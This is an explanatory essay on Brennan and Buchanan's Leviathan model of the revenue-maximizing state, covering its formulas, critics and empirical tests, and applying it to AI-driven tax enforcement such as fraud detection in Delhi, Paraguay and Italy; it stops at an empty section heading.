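# Brennan and Buchanan's Leviathan Model of the State and AI-Enhanced Governments

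## Why Brennan and Buchanan modeled government as a revenue maximizer

The Leviathan model of the state is an economic theory of taxation in which government acts as a monopolist, collecting as much revenue as its constitution allows. Brennan and Buchanan (1980) built it in *The Power to Tax* to work out what people would let government tax, and how, if they set the rules in advance without knowing their own future place in society. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 used the biblical sea monster Leviathan as an image of the sovereign. The book does not discuss artificial intelligence, but the model is relevant to AI-enhanced governments, meaning states that use AI to observe, assess, collect or enforce, because the revenue a Leviathan can raise depends on how easily people can avoid its taxes, and AI may change that.

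James Buchanan (1919–2013), who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, was a founder of public choice, the study of politics that assumes officials and voters pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do. Geoffrey Brennan, an Australian economist, joined him at Virginia Tech and worked at the Public Choice Center there from 1976 to 1983, according to a biographical note to Brennan (2015). An essay on the economics website Econlib presents the assumption about motives as a rule of consistency, arguing that motives are mixed everywhere and that an analyst should not assume people are self-interested in the market but benevolent in the legislature.

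In June 1978, while Brennan and Buchanan were working on the book, California voters passed Proposition 13, which capped property taxes. Most of the state's political establishment had been indifferent or opposed to it. Commentators began to speak of a tax revolt. Brennan and Buchanan had started their work on constitutional tax limits before the vote, but they wrote in their preface that the same book would probably have been ignored in 1960 or 1970.

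### The theory they opposed

Most economists who wrote about taxation at the time assumed that a government needed a fixed sum for public services, and they advised it on the fairest or least damaging way to raise that sum. Brennan and Buchanan objected that such advice presupposes a benevolent despot, a ruler who can adopt any tax and wants to adopt the one that does the most good.

Assumptions about government affect which taxes look attractive. A lump-sum tax is a fixed charge that nobody can reduce by working less or buying something else. If the government must raise a fixed amount of revenue, this tax is ideal because it causes no excess burden, the loss taxpayers suffer beyond the revenue itself when they change their behavior to avoid a tax. But a government that wants as much revenue as possible could use the same tax to take everything a citizen owns.

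In his 2000 foreword, Brennan compared the book with earlier work by how freely policymakers can act and how benevolent they are. Orthodox tax theory assumed benevolent policymakers with wide discretion. Early public choice theory assumed self-interested policymakers under tight control by the electorate, since parties had to please the median voter or lose. Neither covered officials with both discretion and ordinary self-interest, whom economists could already model using the familiar theory of monopoly.

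### Choosing rules, then living under them

Brennan and Buchanan divide politics into two stages. People first agree on a constitution, including a fiscal constitution, the lasting rules on what government may tax and how. In the second stage, ordinary politics, government does what it likes within those rules. People may then wish a rule were different, as a tennis player who has just hit the ball into the net may wish the net were lower, but they accepted the rules beforehand.

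Rules of this kind last through many budgets, so a person choosing them cannot tell whether he will be rich or poor when they apply. Brennan and Buchanan borrow the philosopher John Rawls's term for this condition, the veil of ignorance, though they expect the veil to be only partial in practice. The veil makes agreement possible because people who don't yet know their incomes may all want the same protection. Once they know, any argument about who should pay more is zero-sum. Brennan and Buchanan also accept agreement as the only test of a good tax rule, so their own proposals are predictions about what people would agree to.

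Brennan and Buchanan's approach works only if constitutions can bind governments. Hobbes thought that nothing could bind a sovereign. Brennan and Buchanan reply that constitutional rules seem to have restrained governments historically, but they decline to explain why, and describe their confidence as a "belief, or faith".

### Why elections may restrain too little

Voters can already discipline a government by replacing it. If that worked well enough, tax limits would be unnecessary, so a good part of the case for the model consists of reasons not to rely on elections.

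The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had pointed out that a unanimity rule would protect everyone, since no decision could pass without the consent of each person it affected. But unanimity is too hard to reach, so democracies settle for majorities. To show what majority rule fails to protect, Brennan and Buchanan adapt an example from Anthony Downs, an economist who modeled parties as competitors for votes. Three voters have $300 between them. One party must announce its platform first and offers each voter $100, or (100, 100, 100). Its rival can then offer (101, 101, 0). Two voters gain a dollar each, the rival wins by two votes to one, and $98 is left over. Downs had assumed that parties care only about winning, but a party that also wants to profit from winning keeps the $98.

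Downs believed that parties would lose this power if they had to announce at the same moment. Brennan and Buchanan disagree. Neither party then knows which two voters the other will court, so a party that keeps a little for itself still has some chance of victory. Let p be that chance and S the surplus the party would keep. It maximizes p × S, and at the maximum

(S/p)(dp/dS) = −1,

which means that the party raises its take until another 1 percent of surplus costs it 1 percent of its chance of winning. The surplus at that point is above zero for both parties. The example covers one election only. A party that must face the same voters again, or that fears a newcomer, has reason to take less. Brennan and Buchanan lean the other way and suggest that two parties, like two firms in a market, would find it cheap to collude.

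Real voters also know far less than these three. Learning about public policy takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so most people sensibly remain uninformed. Downs called this rational ignorance, and it makes it easier for officials to mislead voters. Permanent civil servants face even less pressure than elected officials, because they cannot lose an election and usually have no competitor. They also provide both the public services and the information politicians need to judge those services.

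Buchanan had earlier come to distrust majorities for a different reason. In *The Threat of Leviathan*, Buchanan (1975) warned that "Democracy may become its own Leviathan unless constitutional limits are imposed and enforced." In his example, three people vote separately on three projects, each costing $99 and requiring a tax of $33 a head. Each project gives two people $35 each and the third nothing, so all three projects pass, and everyone pays $99 for $70 of benefits. Buchanan's remedy is to make them vote on the projects as a package, which they would reject. No one preys on the voters in this example, and overspending is waste they bring on themselves. By 1980, he and Brennan treated overspending as income for the people who govern.

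### Surplus, and government as one actor

How much officials gain from a tax depends on how much of the money they must spend on citizens. Let R be revenue and α the public-goods share, the fraction of revenue spent on goods and services that citizens want. Spending on these is G = αR. The rest is surplus, which officials can use as they please:

S = R − G = (1 − α)R.

With α at 0.8, a government that raises $100 billion has $20 billion at its discretion, and one that raises $150 billion has $30 billion. As long as α stays fixed, whatever maximizes revenue also maximizes this surplus. Officials may want different things, such as higher incomes, larger budgets or a favorite program, but revenue can stand in for all these aims because more of it helps with each.

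Brennan and Buchanan argue that the approximation holds even if the law requires government to spend every dollar on public goods, because officials who can arrange to pay no tax themselves will want more of those goods than taxpayers do. If the law permits cash transfers only to the poor, officials can still benefit by expanding the agency that hands out the money. The equivalence no longer holds when α varies with revenue, a case the book covers separately.

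Treating government as a single actor is hard to reconcile with public choice. The Econlib essay gives "The government decided to raise taxes" as an example of a sentence that explains nothing until someone says which legislators, committees and agencies did what. Brennan and Buchanan knew this and called their step a "heroic leap". They suggest that officials who each pursue their own ends will together produce something close to maximum revenue, even if no official sets out to, much as buyers and sellers in Adam Smith's market serve the public interest without meaning to. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because economists can derive the market result from assumptions about competition and prices, while Brennan and Buchanan presume the result for officials.

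### A description, or a case to insure against

How much this gap matters depends on how the model is used. As a description of actual governments, it needs evidence. Brennan and Buchanan cited the growth of public spending in the United States from 7 percent of national product in 1902 to well over 30 percent in 1970. They acknowledged the limits of these figures. Growth does not prove that government is too large, and their argument does not explain why elections should have become a weaker restraint over time. Later economists tested the model statistically, with mixed results.

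Their main defense of the model is that Leviathan is a possibility a constitution should guard against, even if it is unlikely. A town may be right to build flood defenses even if the probability of a flood in any year is only 0.01. David Hume gave the same advice in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that "every man ought to be supposed a knave" by those who design constitutions. Brennan and Buchanan returned to the point in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*. Someone who hires a builder will check his reputation and may well trust him, but the lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect against fraud.

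The chapter adds an argument that holds even if people are risk-neutral. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the full monopoly price and the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price. With a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output. If the full monopolist's shortfall is d, the loss is kd² for some constant k. The average shortfall is d/2, and a monopolist with that shortfall would cause a loss of kd²/4. But the average loss across the two groups is kd²/2, twice as much. A model based on average conduct therefore understates the harm, so people who choose rules should assume conduct that is worse than average.

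In this example, a single monopolist who caused the average loss would have a shortfall of about 0.71d, which is above the average shortfall but below the extreme. The arithmetic therefore supports extra suspicion of rulers, but not as much as the Leviathan model assumes. Brennan and Buchanan have two other reasons for pessimism. Political office tends to go to those who want power most, because they compete hardest for it. Mildly generous people may also become selfish to protect themselves if they expect to deal with selfish people.

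A strict rule that insures against bad officials also constrains good ones. In the chapter's example, a balanced-budget requirement might stop a far-sighted government from steadying the economy. The authors accept that how often officials act in the public interest matters to this trade-off. Kogelmann (2015) goes further in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, arguing that every existing defense of the self-interest assumption in constitutional analysis fails, including those from consistency and from increasing costs.

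### Why people who might rule would still want limits

Brennan and Buchanan raise a puzzle about their own two-stage scheme. A person behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be a ruler. If officials gain exactly what taxpayers lose, and everyone has the same chance of holding office, the expected gains and losses cancel, so nobody has a reason to object to an unlimited Leviathan.

One reply is that people dislike risk, and few would accept a high probability of exploitation in return for a small chance of enormous wealth. Brennan and Buchanan find this persuasive but do not want their theory to depend on it, so they give more weight to excess burden. Taxes lead people to work, save or trade less, so taxpayers lose more than officials receive, and the expected value of unlimited taxation is negative for everyone behind the veil. Brennan and Buchanan call this argument decisive because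 virtually every feasible tax creates an excess burden. The argument would therefore lose its force against a government that could tax without altering anyone's behavior.

Their remaining reply would hold even then. Rivals will spend resources fighting for control of a state with unlimited power to tax, as has often happened in military history. Limiting the surplus makes control of the state less worth fighting for.

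### The critics

Brennan and Buchanan's work met harsh criticism. A reviewer of their companion work on money found "fascist" overtones in their view of human motives. Richard Musgrave, the leading public finance economist of his generation, answered *The Power to Tax* in a long 1981 paper, "Leviathan Cometh—Or Does He?" Buchanan (1989) wrote in *Richard Musgrave, public finance, and public choice* that Musgrave aimed the paper explicitly at the book's revenue-maximizing models. Musgrave's standing complaint against public choice was that political agents do not always further their own interests. "Of course he is correct," Buchanan wrote, but he argued that the issue was which abstraction aids understanding. He added that Musgrave had never appreciated the difference between choosing rules and acting within them. That reply defends the model as a precaution when choosing rules, but does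 little to show that it describes how governments behave.

Musgrave and Buchanan debated in Germany in 1998. Musgrave said, "I am skeptical of that model," according to *The Limits of Public Choice*, a hostile review from the Mises Institute. He explained the growth of budgets by Wagner's law, the nineteenth-century thesis that public spending takes a rising share of output as economies develop. Buchanan countered that public goods could account for only about 10 percent of national product, far less than modern states spend, according to a Cato Institute review. That figure does little to settle the dispute, because much of the other spending is social insurance, which Musgrave defended and many voters want. Buchanan summarized their disagreement as "Musgrave trusts politicians; we distrust politicians," according to a review from the free-market foundation FEE.

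Other critics accepted that officials are self-interested but doubted that their combined actions have any consistent aim. They thought government policy resembles a random walk, changing with whichever coalition prevails. Brennan and Buchanan found this plausible but said the case for constitutional limits still held, since an aimless government can also do harm. They also cited the growth of government as evidence that policy has a direction. That growth is evidence against a random walk with no trend, but it is as consistent with Wagner's law as with the Leviathan model.

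Brennan responded in the 2000 foreword to the charge that the book's politics was implausible. He noted, with some irony, that the charge came from defenders of a tradition that had no model of politics at all. He and Buchanan had taken the despot from orthodox public finance and changed only his motives. Brennan conceded that a fuller model of dictatorship might have explained their ideas better. Its ruler would have had to buy the support of the military and other important groups, and to suppress anyone likely to attempt a coup. He and Buchanan left those constraints out so that readers would see how the government resembled an ordinary monopoly.

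## How tax limits restrain Leviathan, and whether the evidence agrees

When a government raises a tax, people usually do less of what is taxed, just as they buy less from a monopolist that raises its price. They work fewer hours, buy something else or do more for themselves at home. In the Leviathan model, these responses are the main check on revenue once elections have failed to restrain the government, so a constitution can limit government by preserving people's ability to respond in these ways.

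### The most a tax can raise

Brennan and Buchanan start with a single tax at a flat rate t. Let Y0 be the size of the tax base, such as a person's earnings, before any tax. The elasticity η measures how strongly the base shrinks: a tax at rate t cuts it by the fraction ηt. Revenue is the rate times what remains:

R = tY0(1 − ηt).

A higher rate brings in more from each dollar still in the base but drives other dollars out. Revenue peaks where the two effects cancel, at the point where the derivative Y0(1 − 2ηt) equals zero. Solving for t gives the revenue-maximizing rate, and putting that rate back into the first equation gives maximum revenue:

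t* = 1/(2η) and R* = Y0/(4η).

At that rate half the base has disappeared. Doubling Y0 doubles maximum revenue, and so does halving η.

An appendix to the chapter defines t as a rate on net income, the part the taxpayer keeps. If t is 0.5, someone who earns $150 pays $50 in tax and keeps $100, so the tax is a third of gross income, compared with half if t is 1.

The formulas assume that each one-point increase in the tax rate shrinks the tax base by the same amount. The excess burden at maximum revenue is then always half the revenue, so taxpayers lose $1.50 for every dollar the government collects. If 80% of revenue goes to public goods (α = 0.8), each dollar of public goods costs taxpayers about $1.88.

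### Why citizens may want an incomplete tax base

Orthodox tax theory favors a comprehensive base, which leaves taxpayers no untaxed alternative. In the book's simplest case, such a base would include money earnings, leisure and anything people produce at home, so nobody could lower his tax by working less. Like a lump-sum tax, a tax on this base is efficient when government needs a fixed sum, but it lets a revenue-maximizing government take everything a person can produce beyond subsistence. A government that may tax only money income has to leave people enough to make earning worthwhile.

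The advice on taxing goods changes in the same way. Economists had recommended heavier taxes on goods that people are reluctant to give up, because these taxes alter behavior least. Brennan and Buchanan show in a simple model that a revenue maximizer would choose the same relative rates. A less responsive base reduces the excess burden when revenue is fixed, but increases it under Leviathan because government raises the tax further.

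A base can also be too small to fund the public goods citizens want. The best base is one whose maximum revenue just pays for those goods after officials have taken their share. Suppose citizens want $80 billion of public goods and α is 0.8. Maximum revenue should then be $100 billion, which a base of $400 billion provides if η is 1. If η later fell to 0.5, the maximum revenue from the same base would rise to $200 billion without any change to the constitution.

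Tax limits may prove too tight as circumstances change, and Brennan and Buchanan concede that it will be hard to tell public demand for looser limits from officials' demand for more money. A proposal widely discussed in late 1979 would have cut payroll and income taxes in return for a value-added tax (VAT), a broad tax on consumption that businesses pay at each stage of production. Brennan and Buchanan were suspicious of it and predicted that the VAT would eventually raise far more than the cuts gave up.

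### How one taxpayer's response protects another

Conventional analysis treats people who move into untaxed activities as a burden on everyone else, who must pay higher rates or accept fewer services. In the Leviathan model, they benefit everyone else because the government lowers the common rate to keep them in the tax base.

An invented example shows the effect. A and B would each earn 100 without tax. A can easily work less and has an η of 1, while B has an η of 0.5. A government free to set separate flat rates charges A 0.5 and B 1, and raises 25 + 50 = 75. If it must charge both the same rate, its revenue is

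R = t[100(1 − t) + 100(1 − 0.5t)] = 200t − 150t²,

which peaks at about 66.7 when t is 2/3.

Government could raise much more by tailoring a tax schedule to each person. People value their first dollars of income more than their last, so it could start with a high rate and lower it as earnings rise, always leaving the taxpayer barely willing to earn the next dollar. It would then capture the whole benefit A and B get from earning money instead of choosing the untaxed alternative. On a graph of rates against earnings, this benefit is the area of a triangle with a base of 100 and a height of 1/η, which is 50 for A and 100 for B.

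| Rule | Revenue | Excess burden | Benefit left to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same flat rate for both | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Separate flat rates | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Tailored regressive schedules | 150 | 0 | 0 |

Uniformity, the rule that everyone faces the same tax schedule, helps B most. If A were as unresponsive as B, the common rate would be 1 instead of 2/3. A does worse under the common rate than under a separate one. But a person behind the veil of ignorance, with an even chance of being A or B, can expect to keep 25 under a common rate and only 18.75 under separate rates.

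Uniformity helps even if the law allows regressive schedules. In the example, a single schedule for both people could raise at most 100, because taking all of B's benefit would drive A out of the tax base, and a schedule that A would accept leaves B with 50. Requiring progressive rates is a less reliable protection. Exempting the first part of everyone's income always reduces maximum revenue, but a schedule with a second, higher rate on higher incomes can raise more than a flat tax if richer people respond much less to taxes than poorer people do.

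The book acknowledges that perfect tailoring makes each dollar of public goods cheaper for citizens. In the example, moving from separate flat rates to tailored schedules doubles revenue, from 75 to 150, but raises the total cost to taxpayers by only a third, from 112.5 to 150. Brennan and Buchanan calculate that citizens would prefer tailoring even to a flat tax that already paid for the amount of public goods they wanted, as long as their elasticity of demand for public goods was above 0.75. Losing untaxed alternatives is therefore not always bad for citizens, even in a model this pessimistic about government, provided that α does not fall as revenue grows.

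Brennan and Buchanan doubted that governments could tailor taxes on ordinary goods to each buyer. Whoever faced the lowest rate would buy for everyone else, people would stockpile, and monitoring what each person finally consumed would probably cost too much. Income is easier to tax this way because people cannot readily get someone else to earn it for them.

### Retroactive taxes and taxes on capital

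The argument so far assumes that people know the tax rate before deciding how much to earn. A surprise tax on last year's income cannot change how much anyone worked last year, so it would count as efficient under orthodox theory, as Brennan pointed out in his foreword. The Leviathan model explains why lawyers are right to object to such a tax. People cannot avoid it by earning less, so the government can take all of last year's income.

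Chapter 5 of the book describes a person who works in one period and lives on savings in the next. If government can set the tax after he has saved, it will take everything. If he expects this, he saves nothing and government collects nothing. Both would gain from a binding promise about the rate. A ruler who expects to stay in power may tax less even without such a promise, to encourage more saving, but a ruler with little time left in power has no such reason.

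Citizens may face this danger only occasionally. In the book's example, each period brings a one-in-ten chance of a government that confiscates all income after people have earned it. Other governments tax income at 10 percent. The expected rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 percent, so a risk-neutral person will work as little as he would under a certain 19 percent tax in every period.

Brennan and Buchanan conclude that a constitution should require government to announce tax rates in advance and keep to them. Advance notice protects income better than capital. A worker who hears of a new tax can cut his hours, but a saver cannot quickly undo what he has already saved. A tax on existing capital is therefore always partly retroactive, and citizens who fear an occasional Leviathan should prefer to let government tax income rather than capital.

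### Federalism and exit

People can also shrink the tax base through exit, which means moving themselves or their assets out of a government's reach. If moving cost nothing and people didn't care where they lived, competing governments could extract no surplus, because residents would leave any place that taxed them more than its services were worth. In practice, people have reasons to stay, such as beaches, oil or old friends, and a government can tax them up to the value they place on staying. Governments can therefore extract the most in the most attractive places.

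Brennan and Buchanan see federalism as a partial substitute for tax limits. The central government guarantees free movement within the country, while local governments raise and spend much of the money. When jurisdictions are small and numerous, people don't have to move far to leave one, and local governments find it harder to collude. They are wary of revenue sharing because they think a central government that collects taxes for local ones and divides the proceeds is enforcing a cartel.

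Competition among localities can also go too far. If a public good benefits the whole country regardless of who pays, residents will leave any locality that taxes them for it, and in the extreme case no locality will provide it. The authors say it is impossible to determine in advance whether this loss is larger than what a central Leviathan would waste.

### Does decentralization shrink government?

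The federalism chapter predicts that "total government intrusion into the economy should be smaller," other things equal, where taxes and spending are more decentralized. Economists have tested this prediction the most. In *Searching for Leviathan*, Oates (1985) compared total government spending with fiscal centralization and found no support for the prediction. Later studies reached conflicting results, in part because they looked at different kinds of spending and measured decentralization differently.

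The measure of decentralization matters because the book predicts restraint only where local governments raise their own money. *New Evidence on Fiscal Decentralization and the Size of Government* (2005) reports that in 18 OECD countries, decentralized taxation went with a smaller public sector and decentralized spending with a larger one. But the reduction seems to have come from lower social security transfers, which suggests another explanation. Local governments may find it hard to redistribute income when high earners can leave.

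*Decentralized Taxation and the Size of Government*, a study of Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998, associates tax competition with smaller government. It also associates tax exporting, which shifts taxes onto outsiders, with higher revenue. The book also predicts the second result, using the example of Bermuda, whose citizens have little reason to limit a hotel room tax that foreigners mostly pay.

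Qiao, Ding and Liu examined 76 countries from 1972 to 2013 and found that decentralization was associated with smaller government, but the association was weaker in more democratic countries. This is what one would expect if the ability to move to another jurisdiction matters more when elections do less to restrain rulers.

None of these correlations shows what governments want. Benevolent governments that compete for mobile taxpayers may also cut taxes, even so far that they can no longer pay for services their citizens value. Decentralization would then shrink government and make people worse off. Oates acknowledged in a footnote that "other sorts of models besides Leviathan could produce such an outcome."

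*Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?* (Brülhart and Jametti, 2019) uses data on 365 Swiss municipalities from 1990 to 2009 to try to separate the two explanations. In some municipalities, citizens set taxes at town meetings or must approve large fiscal decisions in a referendum, while officials elsewhere have more freedom. Brülhart and Jametti treated direct control by citizens as a sign of relatively benevolent government, which left 50 municipalities in the "Leviathan" group and 10 that switched between groups.

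Their test relies on two opposite errors that small municipalities tend to make. A small municipality ignores most of the harm its low taxes do to its neighbors, which pushes its taxes down. It also ignores most of the harm its high taxes do to its canton, which taxes the same income, and this pushes them up. If smaller municipalities have higher taxes where citizens are in control, the upward push must be stronger, and taxes there are already too high. In that case, if smaller municipalities have lower taxes where officials are in control, the lower taxes would be good for residents.

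Brülhart and Jametti measured smallness as the percentage of a canton's population living outside the municipality. Where citizens had control, a 1 percent increase in smallness went with taxes about 0.40 percent higher. Where officials had more freedom, the figure was 0.43 lower, at about −0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Competition seems to have canceled the upward pressure on taxes in these municipalities, but the study does not establish that it lowered taxes. The 0.43 difference is itself significant only at the 10 percent level in this test. It is more significant when the authors follow the same municipalities over time, but that comparison depends on the few that changed their system.

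Giving officials more freedom raised taxes by a modest estimated 3 percent in a municipality of average size relative to its canton. That is about a tenth of a percentage point on the average municipal rate of 3.7 percent for a married couple with median income. The gap was 25 percent in the municipality that was largest relative to its canton, which held more than a third of the canton's people and so faced little competition within it. When officials were compared only with town meetings, the gap at average relative size was 9 percent.

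These effects are small for a model in which officials take all they can. Brülhart and Jametti expect larger ones elsewhere, because voters can call referendums even in many of the municipalities they class as Leviathans. Their method also relies on town meetings serving citizens well, but they cite research on Sweden after 1919, where local elites often took control of such meetings and spent less on public welfare.

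### Do efficient taxes enlarge government?

The book's warning about the VAT implies a different test. If government spends whatever it can raise, countries with broad, flat taxes should have larger governments. *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government* (Becker and Mulligan, 2003) found this pattern in a broad sample of countries between 1973 and 1990. NBER's *More Efficient Tax Systems Lead to Bigger Government* (1999), a summary of an earlier version, gives the example of the American payroll tax, which rose from 2 percent in the 1930s to 15 percent after 21 increases. But the tax pays for pensions and medical care for older people, and many voters wanted those programs to grow.

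Countries that want large governments may also choose efficient taxes to pay for them. Becker and Mulligan looked for this reverse effect in wartime defense spending, oil shocks and grants between governments, and concluded that spending did not determine tax structure. In their own model, though, groups that want public money compete with taxpayers, who resist a tax less when it does less damage. Efficient taxes enlarge government in this model because political pressure works, whereas Brennan and Buchanan assume that it mostly fails.

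A benevolent government would also collect more revenue after adopting a VAT. Keen and Lockwood (2007), in *The Value Added Tax*, prove that a new tax lowers the cost of raising an extra dollar if and only if it leads an optimizing government to collect a larger share of national income. A government that serves its citizens buys more public goods when they become cheaper, so higher revenue does not show that officials are exploiting anyone.

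The size of the increase is also in dispute. Keen and Lockwood used data on 143 countries over 25 years. According to the tax policy site Austaxpolicy, they found that a VAT raised the ratio of revenue to national income by about 4.5 percent, for example from 20 to 20.9 percent of income, and by more in rich countries. Alavuotunki, Haapanen and Pirttilä, in *The Effects of the Value-Added Tax on Revenue and Inequality*, used newer data and found no positive effect on revenue. To isolate the tax's effect, they used countries' tendency to adopt a VAT after their neighbors do.

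Their result counts against the Leviathan model, which predicts that a broad new tax will raise revenue wherever the old taxes were already at their limit. It does not do so decisively, because many poorer countries introduced a VAT while giving up tariffs, and the new revenue may have replaced the old. Austaxpolicy also attributes the result to cash transactions, corruption, the informal economy and a lack of information about the true tax base. A VAT in such a country may legally cover a broad base, but officials can tax only a much narrower one.

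## What AI changes in the state's capacity to tax

The law may allow a government to tax far more income than its officials can find. AI could narrow that gap and make taxes harder to evade. Applying Brennan and Buchanan's model to AI means putting new values into the formulas in their 1980 book, so the results are inferences from the model, not claims from the book.

AI could raise maximum revenue, R* = Y0/(4η), through either term. Software that finds unreported income adds it to the base and raises Y0. Software that makes income harder to hide leaves people with fewer ways to respond to a higher rate, which lowers η. AI might also predict how each person would respond to a tax rate, which a government would need to know to tailor rates to individuals.

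Suppose officials can see 100 of income and η is 1, so R* is 25. AI then uncovers another 20 of income and lowers η to 0.8. With these invented numbers, maximum revenue becomes

R* = 120/(4 × 0.8) = 37.5,

an increase of half. The larger base alone would have raised it to 30, and the lower elasticity alone to 31.25. The revenue-maximizing rate also rises, from 0.5 to 0.625.

The effects on Y0 and η are easy to count twice. Income that people would hide at any tax rate is missing from Y0, while income they hide only when the rate is high enough contributes to η. Enforcement can lower η only so far, because people also respond to taxes by working less. If hiding accounts for 0.2 of an elasticity of 1, even perfect detection leaves η at 0.8.

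### How many tax agencies use AI

Surveys disagree about how many tax agencies use AI, but all show rapid growth. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions, reports that 9 percent of tax agencies used AI in 2016 and 69 percent in 2023, when another 24 percent were introducing it. *Over 75% Of OECD Tax Authorities Using AI, Report Says* (Pinner, 2025) puts the share in OECD countries at more than 75 percent in 2024. Mittra, Siwale and colleagues report lower figures, 26 percent in 2018 and 48 percent in 2023, in *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, a toolkit from the International Growth Centre, which studies developing economies. They also attribute their figures to the OECD, and the 2023 figure seems to come from a separate OECD inventory of tax technology.

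Tax agencies use AI most often to detect fraud and evasion, according to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026). But they also use it to answer taxpayers' questions and manage workloads, so the adoption figures are weak evidence about revenue.

### Making hidden income visible

The best evidence that it matters how much income and trade the tax agency can see comes from records that can be collected without AI. In Denmark, where employers report wages directly to the tax agency, a study by Kleven and colleagues found almost no evasion on those wages. Mittra and colleagues put the evasion rate for self-employed workers at 44.9 percent. They also cite research attributing part of a 27.1 percent increase in China's VAT revenue to electronic invoicing. In Peru, a study of more than 53,000 firms found that electronic invoicing raised reported sales, purchases and value added by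 more than 5 percent in the first year and by 10 to 15 percent by the fourth.

AI can add most where no third party reports the income or property. Greece has used it to find undeclared buildings by comparing satellite images, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025). The Greek authorities are also looking for new swimming pools this way.

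Elsewhere, AI helps inspectors choose what to inspect. In Paraguay, researchers designed an algorithm to pick out high-risk shipments at customs. IGC's *Intelligent taxation and AI* reports that the share of inspected shipments with fraud rose from 18 to 73 percent, while the number of full inspections fell by about 70 percent. The number of fraudulent shipments caught therefore rose much less than the share did, and most of the benefit is that honest importers wait less. If officials had previously opened 100 shipments and found fraud in 18, they would now open 30 and find it in about 22.

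The gain was larger in Italy, where researchers found that replacing the least productive 10 percent of audits with cases chosen by an algorithm raised detected evasion by 38 percent, according to IGC. The agency still has to prove each case and collect the money before detected evasion becomes revenue.

### Closing routes of evasion

Electronic fiscal devices are tills that send a record of each sale to the tax agency. Governments introduced them to stop shops from underreporting sales. Mittra and colleagues report that VAT revenue rose by 5.4 percent in Rwanda but did not rise in Kenya or Zambia, and preliminary evidence suggests it fell in Zambia. After Ethiopia introduced similar machines, VAT rose by 48 percent and income taxes by 12 percent. Most countries that adopted the devices reported that firms found ways around them.

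Some agencies also collect data they don't use. In Uganda, buyers and sellers reported different values for their trade in 79 percent of the monthly records for pairs of firms, and the tax agency did not notice, though a simple comparison would have revealed the mismatches. AI may be more useful when buyers and sellers coordinate false reports, because the reports then match and officials have to look for suspicious patterns along the whole supply chain.

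Under a VAT, a firm subtracts the tax on its purchases from the tax on its sales, so it can lower its bill with an invoice for a purchase that never happened. "Ghost" or "bogus" firms exist only to issue such invoices. Ecuador's tax agency identified clients of ghost firms, who made $20.6 million in back payments within three months. IGC describes this as an 81 percent increase, while *Enhancing Revenue Collection Capacity through Automation* (Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 13.7 percent increase in tax payments among the firms notified. The two figures probably measure different things. Mittra and colleagues count the case as a success for AI, but Gupta and colleagues describe the search for ghost firms as intensive and costly, so the payments cannot be credited to AI alone.

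### The bogus firms of Delhi

Press reports put Delhi's losses to bogus firms at about $300 million a year, according to *Who's bogus?* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2018). The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the city's VAT returns to find these firms. The data labelled only the bogus firms that officials had already caught, so any other firm might be honest or might have escaped notice. The researchers examined who sold to whom, looking for signs such as circular trading and impossible profit margins. They estimated that the model could help recover $15–40 million a year.

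Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, tested the approach in the field. Inspectors visited firms that the model had flagged, while the researchers held back a randomly chosen group for comparison. The model was accurate at identifying firms that did not exist. Even so, the inspections led to no significant increase in canceled registrations or in tax recovered. (The researchers place the trial only in "an Indian state". Mittra and colleagues say it was Delhi, though ICTD's *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data* describes a plan for related work in Punjab.)

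EDI's *Who is Bogus?*, a plan for the Delhi project, asked whether the bottleneck was finding the firms, collecting the money or corruption. The trial suggests that finding the firms was not enough. Barwahwala and colleagues blame difficulty fitting the model into the tax department's existing systems, and Mittra and colleagues add that audit teams lacked the resources to act on its findings. But Barwahwala and colleagues also blame selection bias. According to IGC, the model was trained on data that only partly matched the violations officials could legally act on. More diligent officials might therefore have recovered less than the estimate implied.

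Senegal had similar trouble with a risk score that did not use machine learning. Officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if the algorithm had chosen it than if an inspector had. Their reluctance may have been partly reasonable, because the audits that inspectors chose uncovered more evasion.

A much simpler rule worked better in Delhi. In August 2021, India's online tax system began automatically blocking firms from issuing tax credits to their customers if the firms had not filed payment returns for two months. Gupta and colleagues studied the firms most likely to be creating fake credits, which made up about 0.3 percent of taxpayers but issued 60 percent of the excess credits. These firms did not start paying, and many stopped filing altogether. But their customers, who could no longer use the credits, paid 5 percent more tax over the next eight months.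 Gupta and colleagues estimate the gain at 1.6 to 5.4 billion rupees a year (about $22–73 million), or roughly 1 percent of Delhi's net collections from the tax and 2 to 5 percent of suspected evasion.

The customers did not replace the lost credits or find another way to evade the tax within those eight months, and their sales did not fall. This is consistent with a lower η, but the study did not estimate η, and eight months may be too short for new forms of evasion to develop.

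AI agents, which can carry out long series of tasks with little supervision, might extend this kind of automation to cases that a simple rule cannot settle. An agent could assemble the evidence against a suspected bogus firm, draft the notices and pursue the case until someone paid. Mittra and colleagues use a standard economic model to show why these later steps matter:

chance of conviction = chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the evasion × chance of conviction once it does.

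AI has so far mostly raised the first two. Because the three multiply, better detection achieves little if the last is close to zero.

Early signs suggest that AI speeds up some tax enforcement work. An OECD official said that some agencies had cut the time they spent tracking VAT non-compliance from nine months to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026). But an AI agent can't visit an address to see whether a firm exists or collect from a shell company with no assets. Where corrupt officials are the obstacle, it would help only if they couldn't overrule it. Some of the delay also comes from deliberate human oversight. The Australian Taxation Office says that humans supervise every decision affecting taxpayers, and Mittra and colleagues call such oversight "non-negotiable".

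### Prediction and individual tax rates

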